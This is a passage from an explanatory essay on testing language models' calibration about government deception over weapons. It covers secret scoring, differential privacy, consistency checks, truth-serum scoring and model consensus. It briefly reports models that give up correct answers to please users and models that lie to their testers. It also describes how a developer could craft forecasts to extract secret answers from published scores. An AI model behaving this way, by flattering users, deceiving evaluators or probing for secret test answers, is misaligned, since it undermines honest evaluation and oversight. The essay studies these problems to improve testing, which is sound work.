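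This method's weakness is that the tester also invents the deception. Students who joke about starships, or researchers who follow a written rule, deceive less skilfully than a ministry that has studied its target for years. A model could score well on tests about invented missiles and still accept the claimed range of the Tarn.

### Scoring behind closed doors

An intelligence agency that already knows the truth about some secret weapons could ask a model about them, compare the model's probabilities with the agency's files, and publish only the average score. This would test current models on real deceptions without waiting 25 years.

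But the average can reveal the secrets. Suppose everyone knows that a model gave a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a missile can fly 2,000 kilometres. If the agency publishes a Brier score of 0.04, which is (0.8 − 1)², readers can infer that the claim is true, whereas a score of 0.64 would show them that it is false.

Averaging over two claims doesn't help. With forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6, every combination of answers has a different average:

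| First claim (0.8) | Second claim (0.6) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.10 |
| True | False | 0.20 |
| False | True | 0.40 |
| False | False | 0.50 |

Rounding to one decimal place changes none of these numbers. Keeping the forecasts secret would help, but anyone who knows the questions can ask the same public model.

Averaging the score over more questions helps hide the individual answers. With 20 claims there are 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. If the forecasts have two decimal places, the average score can take at most 1,001 values, so a typical average fits many combinations. An extreme average can still reveal every answer. For example, if the model gave 0.9 to every claim and the average is 0.01, all 20 claims are true.

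A dishonest developer could also choose the forecasts to extract the answers. Since *c* is either 0 or 1, each claim's score equals *f*² + *c*(1 − 2*f*). The developer knows all the *f*² terms and can subtract them, leaving 1 − 2*f* for each true claim and 0 for each false one. With six forecasts of 0.51, 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.82, the amounts left if the claims are true are −0.02, −0.04, −0.08, −0.16, −0.32 and −0.64. Each is twice the one before, so any total can come from only one set of true claims, and the exact average reveals all six answers.

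Repeated tests can also reveal whether a secret claim is true. Suppose a developer submits two versions of a model that assign the same probabilities to 99 of 100 claims, but the first gives the last claim a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.5. The second version's average score will be 0.0021 higher if the claim is true and 0.0039 lower if it is false. Rounding to two decimal places will usually hide such a small difference, but the agency can't promise that it always will, because the difference will sometimes push the average across a rounding boundary.

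### Adding noise

The agency can give a stronger guarantee of secrecy by adding random noise to the published score, a method called differential privacy. With 100 claims, changing one secret answer moves the average Brier score by at most 0.01. If the agency draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 0.01, any published score is at most 2.7 times as likely under one answer to a given claim as under the other.

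This is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, so it limits what a rival can learn. A foreign analyst who thought a claim equally likely to be true or false could become at most 73 percent sure either way. An agency might want a stricter limit. Making the noise ten times larger would hold the analyst to about 52 percent, but the average error would be 0.1, too large to tell a good model from a useless one. With 1,000 claims, the agency could have both the stricter limit and an average error of 0.01, but few agencies are likely to have that many settled questions about foreign weapons that they would risk on a test.

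The limit weakens with repeated scoring. Ten scores on the same 1,000 questions, each with fresh noise, would together let the analyst reach 73 percent again. The logarithmic score is a poor choice because, when the forecast is 0.99, a claim scores 0.01 if true and 4.6 if false, and hiding that difference takes much more noise.

Adding noise to published scores can hide whether a single claim is true without hiding the overall pattern. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 statements by one ministry, and the published average Brier score is about 0.73. Roughly 90 of the statements must be false. Nobody learns which ones from the score, but the ministry learns that a foreign agency has seen through most of its deceptions. The list of questions can be just as revealing, since an agency that can grade a claim about the Tarn's fuel must know something about the fuel. The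 agency could keep the list secret, but outsiders would then have to trust that the questions were fair.

Outsiders would also have to trust the agency's answer key. In 2002, American agencies would have marked a model wrong for doubting that Iraq had chemical weapons. An agency can also deceive people about a score or about its own country's weapons. As a partial safeguard, the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the answer key combined with a long random number, which would prevent anyone from testing guesses against it. When the files become public, anyone could check that the agency had not changed the key after seeing the model's answers.

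### Classified tests so far

Governments do test AI models in secret, but mostly for purposes other than scoring calibration. Since 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has examined Anthropic's Claude models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic doesn't publish the results and says the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect nuclear secrets. In 2025 the two reported that a classifier they developed together distinguished worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

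The arrangement shows that a company and a nuclear agency can work together while exchanging only summary results. It measures whether a model contains or reveals too much information. A calibration test would measure whether the model's confidence in public claims matches the secret facts, and no government appears to have published such a score.

In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the best volunteers in a government forecasting tournament had done about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts with access to secret reports. The figure became famous, but the scoring was secret, so readers could not see the analysts' forecasts or check how the comparison had handled easy and hard questions. A secret score for a language model would have the same weakness unless the agency also published the number of questions, the scoring rule, the amount of noise and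 the score of a simple baseline, such as a program that treats every official claim as true.

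## Scoring answers without access to the truth

Few testers will see what intelligence agencies know about a state's weapons. They can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, compare its answers with those of other models or people, and grade its reasoning. Researchers have tried these methods on forecasts, exam questions and trivia, where they could later compare the resulting scores with the right answers. None of their studies concerned propaganda or deception about weapons.

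### Probabilities that have to fit together

Either a claim or its negation is true, so their probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a model answers three questions about the Tarn, each in a separate conversation:

| Claim | Model's probability |
|---|---|
| The Tarn can fly at least 1,900 kilometres | 0.70 |
| The Tarn cannot fly 1,900 kilometres | 0.40 |
| The Tarn can fly at least 1,400 kilometres | 0.65 |

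The two probabilities for 1,900 kilometres add up to 1.10 instead of 1. The probability for 1,400 kilometres should be at least 0.70, because a missile that can fly 1,900 kilometres can also fly 1,400. A tester can find both faults without knowing anything about the missile.

A model that does this regularly is certainly miscalibrated. If it gave 0.70 to each of 100 claims and 0.40 to each of their negations, 70 of the claims and 40 of the negations would have to be true for perfect calibration, which is impossible. Changing the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35 would lower the pair's average Brier score by 0.0025, whatever the Tarn's real range is.

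Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such faults by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model. For a probability *p* of the claim and *q* of its negation, the profit is:

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The profit is zero if *p* and *q* add up to one. It is about 0.011 for the Tarn, just above the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. The measure is stricter near certainty. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15 also add up to 1.10 but give a profit of 0.030.

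The team applied ten kinds of check to forecasters built on eight language models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. Forecasters with fewer inconsistencies generally had better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. For all the checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The most informative check was whether P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B), with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, so it is unreliable by itself.

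Stronger models are better at everything, which may explain part of the correlation. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 also passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o mini, to satisfy particular checks, it became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. This may be because removing a contradiction helps very little if the model has misjudged the evidence, as in the Tarn example, where the gain was 0.0025.

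### Consistent and deceived

A model that gave full weight to the ministry's claims might assign a probability of 0.95 that the Tarn can fly 1,900 kilometres, 0.05 that it can't, and 0.97 that it can fly 1,400. These numbers pass both checks. If the real range is 1,400 kilometres, the model's Brier score for the 1,900-kilometre claim is 0.90, close to the worst possible. A model that also gave weight to conflicting evidence might produce a slightly different number each time and fail the checks. A good cover story makes the checks even less reliable because its claims are consistent with each other.

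In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's answers to related questions reveal how firmly it holds a belief. They took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompts, its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent, so consistent answers were poor evidence of a firm belief.

Their alternative adds about eight "neighbour" questions on related facts. The score is the share of correct answers to the main question, multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbours. For example, a model that always gets the main question right, and gets four neighbours right 90, 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time, scores about 0.75. The researchers then put pressure on the models, for instance by showing them other agents that agreed on a wrong answer. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100 to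 82.4 percent on the facts with the highest neighbour scores, and from 99.4 to 70.8 percent on those with the lowest.

This score requires the right answers, and nobody outside the government knows the Tarn's range. A tester could instead count answers that match the official account, but that would measure how thoroughly the model had learned the account. Correct answers about related facts would also be weak evidence that the model has the range right, because deceivers surround a false figure with true ones.

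Xu and colleagues also trained a model to keep its answers when the context changed. On newly learned facts, its average accuracy under pressure was 60.6 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for the best alternative training method. They warn that someone could use such training to protect false beliefs from correction. A model trained this way on the ministry's figure might ignore a foreign ship's tracking data when a search returned it.

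### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The information score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

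The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30 percent of respondents say a missile test failed and the predicted share is 15 percent, each of those respondents scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. A separate prediction score is zero for anyone who predicted the shares exactly and negative for everyone else, which gives respondents a reason to predict carefully.

Honest answers score higher because people's own evidence affects what they expect others to say. Suppose the respondents are technicians at the test site, who all initially think there is a 40 percent chance that the test failed. Each then independently sees one piece of evidence. If the test failed, 30 percent of them see a sign of failure, and if it succeeded, only 3 percent do. By Bayes' rule, technicians who saw a sign of failure predict that 26 percent of their colleagues will say the test failed, and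 the rest predict 12 percent. If the test did fail, the geometric mean of these predictions is 15 percent, half the actual share of 30 percent.

The technicians do not know whether it failed, so each has to consider both possibilities. If all the others are honest, the expected information scores are:

| What the technician saw | Score for answering "failed" | Score for answering "succeeded" |
|---|---|---|
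| A sign of failure | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| No sign of failure | −0.71 | 0.01 |

In both rows, the honest answer has the higher expected score. An outsider can also use the same numbers to help find the truth. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one more common than predicted. If the test failed, 70 percent of the technicians wrongly say it succeeded, but the rule still picks "failed" because that answer is more common than predicted. If the test succeeded, only 3 percent say it failed, fewer than the predicted 12 percent, so the rule picks "succeeded".

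These results assume many respondents who share the same starting beliefs, reason by Bayes' rule and hold independent evidence. Suppose instead that the technicians know about the test only from the ministry's press release. All of them say the test succeeded and predict that everyone else will say so. The information score is ln(1/1), or zero, whether or not the test succeeded.

A government that wanted to hide a successful test could also exploit the method by showing 30 percent of the technicians false signs of failure. "Failed" would again be twice as common as predicted, so the surprisingly popular rule would pick it. The rule is meant to find a minority with better information, but it can't distinguish that minority from a deceived one.

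### When the respondents are language models

A tester can ask one model the same question 100 times, with some randomness in its answers. If the model predicts that 15 answers will be "failed" but 30 are, the information score for "failed" is positive. But none of the 100 copies has evidence that the others lack, so the positive score shows only that the model underestimated how often it would answer "failed".

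The method can still make a model more honest about what it believes. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's score to train a model that tended to agree with mistaken users even when it had the right answer. After training, the share of cases in which the model changed its answer under pressure fell from 23 to 4 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. The researchers note that the score concerns the model's own belief, not the correct answer. If the model believed the Tarn's official range, this training could make it defend that figure against a user who doubted it.

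Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 125 answers per question from five open models and tried five methods of combining them, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. None consistently improved accuracy. On questions about events after the models' training, all five methods did about as well as chance.

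For 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time. The exam excluded questions that leading models could answer, so this result is less striking than it looks. The samples were also small, with 100 questions in each of the other tests. The models' shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Some pairs of models even tended to choose the same letter when the prompt was a random string of characters with no right answer, so shared facts in their training text can't fully explain the agreement.

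*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how similar such mistakes are in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of people. For *n* forecasters with equally large errors and a correlation of ρ between them, averaging multiplies the error variance by:

(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15 percent of the variance. Averaging three independent forecasters would remove 67 percent.

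Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' answers, the errors of judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

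Voting does help in some tests. In *Consensus Is All You Need* (2025), four strong models scored 93.3 percent by majority vote, while the best of them scored 89.4 percent alone. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models can identify correct solutions to reasoning problems, provided their errors are not closely correlated. Models can go wrong at different steps of a mathematical problem, but they would all be relying on one announcement for the Tarn's range, so a false figure in it could mislead them all.

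Another method grades a model by how much its report helps an "expert" model predict what other models will report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) presents the method as resistant to deception by strong models if the experts are honest. This addresses models that lie to their testers, but it offers little protection if a ministry has misled every model, including the honest experts.

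### Reciprocal scoring

Some forecasting questions never get an answer, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two groups, and giving larger prizes to those who more closely predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth should do the same.

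To test the idea, the researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions about the near future, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told each person, at random, that prizes would depend on accuracy, closeness to a panel of elite forecasters, or luck. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for those paid for matching the panel, and −0.34 for those paid by luck. On a secondary measure that covered the whole range of each forecast, paying for accuracy worked slightly better than paying for matching the panel.

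This is good evidence that people work as hard to match able forecasters as they do to match reality. But the panel members were competing for accuracy prizes on the same questions, so the truth still influenced the forecasts that people were trying to match. Nobody could offer a panel such prizes for accuracy about the Tarn.

Karger and colleagues applied the method to questions without known answers. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies or policy combinations would change American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues say the teams' recommendations stand up well in hindsight. The teams' agreement alone cannot show this, because both were reading the same public research.

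Reciprocal scoring could reward a shared error. Its mathematical model assumes that each forecaster receives an independent clue that is right on average. A planted missile range violates this assumption because it moves everyone's clues in the same direction. If both groups answer 2,000 kilometres, all the forecasters receive perfect scores, regardless of the missile's actual range.

An analyst with better information would lose by using it. In the model, forecasters care about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. The best forecast is then:

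(α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

Suppose an analyst has seen flight data that suggests 1,400 kilometres but expects the other group to say 2,000. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she should report (1,400 + 3 × 2,000)/4, or 1,850 kilometres.

Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5 percent. Denial keeps individual chances much lower than 10 percent. At 0.1 percent each, the team would miss the information 95 percent of the time.

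### Grading the reasoning

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest that forecasters could also predict one another's judgments of how insightful an explanation is. For a disputed weapon, a grader could use a more specific checklist: whether the model names its sources, counts copies of a claim once, states what the source gains, and says what evidence would change its estimate. Suppose a model answers:

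> I put the chance that the Tarn's range is 2,000 kilometres at 45 percent. The figure comes only from the defence ministry, which wants to deter a neighbour, and other sites repeat it. Foreign tracking of a full-range flight would change my estimate.

This answer meets all four requirements whether the Tarn can fly 1,400 kilometres or 2,000. It would still meet them if the last number were 95 percent, so the grader should also check that the probability fits the reasoning.

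Studies of human forecasters suggest that such grades are somewhat correlated with accuracy. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, collected 55,463 forecasts with written explanations from a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as using statistics or showing extreme confidence, and the researchers combined the scores into one grade. The grade's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for a single forecast and 0.51 for a forecaster's whole season. One of the most useful patterns was whether the explanation matched the stated probability.

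The grades were more useful for identifying bad forecasts than good ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by grade, the Brier score relative to the crowd's improved by 0.09 from the worst group to the third-worst, but by only 0.02 within the top three. Such a grade could therefore help a tester reject careless answers about the Tarn, but it would hardly distinguish between careful ones.

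On a smaller sample from the same tournament, human graders' ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the automated grade. The graders strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. On a separate set of newer forecasts, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the automated grade did.

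The study provides little evidence about assessing a source's credibility, the skill most needed to deal with weapons deception. This was one of the 60 patterns, but Karvetski and colleagues dropped it from the analysis because it appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the explanations. The forecasters also wrote their explanations without knowing the grading scheme. A model trained on the checklist might add a sentence about the ministry's motives to every answer without changing how much weight it gives the ministry's claims.

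### Calibration or good conduct

Supporters of these methods can argue that calibration depends on a forecaster's habits, which testers can observe without knowing the right answers. Contradictory probabilities prove miscalibration on any subject, secret or not. Paleka and colleagues expect the link between consistency and accuracy to extend to questions that will take years to resolve. The grades for written explanations also correlated with forecasters' accuracy on new data, at 0.46, slightly below the original 0.51.

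Critics can reply that calibration means matching outcomes, so a score that never uses outcomes must measure something else. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that agreement, stated confidence and predicted popularity can't distinguish a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. The links between good reasoning and accuracy were also found in subjects where nobody was falsifying the evidence, and a deceiver can lead a model to the wrong answer without impairing its reasoning.

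The critics are right that, where deception is possible, good scores do not show that a model's probabilities match the facts, though bad scores are still a good reason to distrust it. Two models that differ only in how often they assume a government bluffs can reach very different probabilities, as in the earlier example of a new weapon. Both could give perfectly consistent answers that name the source, explain its motive and list the evidence that would change their probabilities. To find out which is better calibrated, a tester would need to know how often the government's announcements are false.
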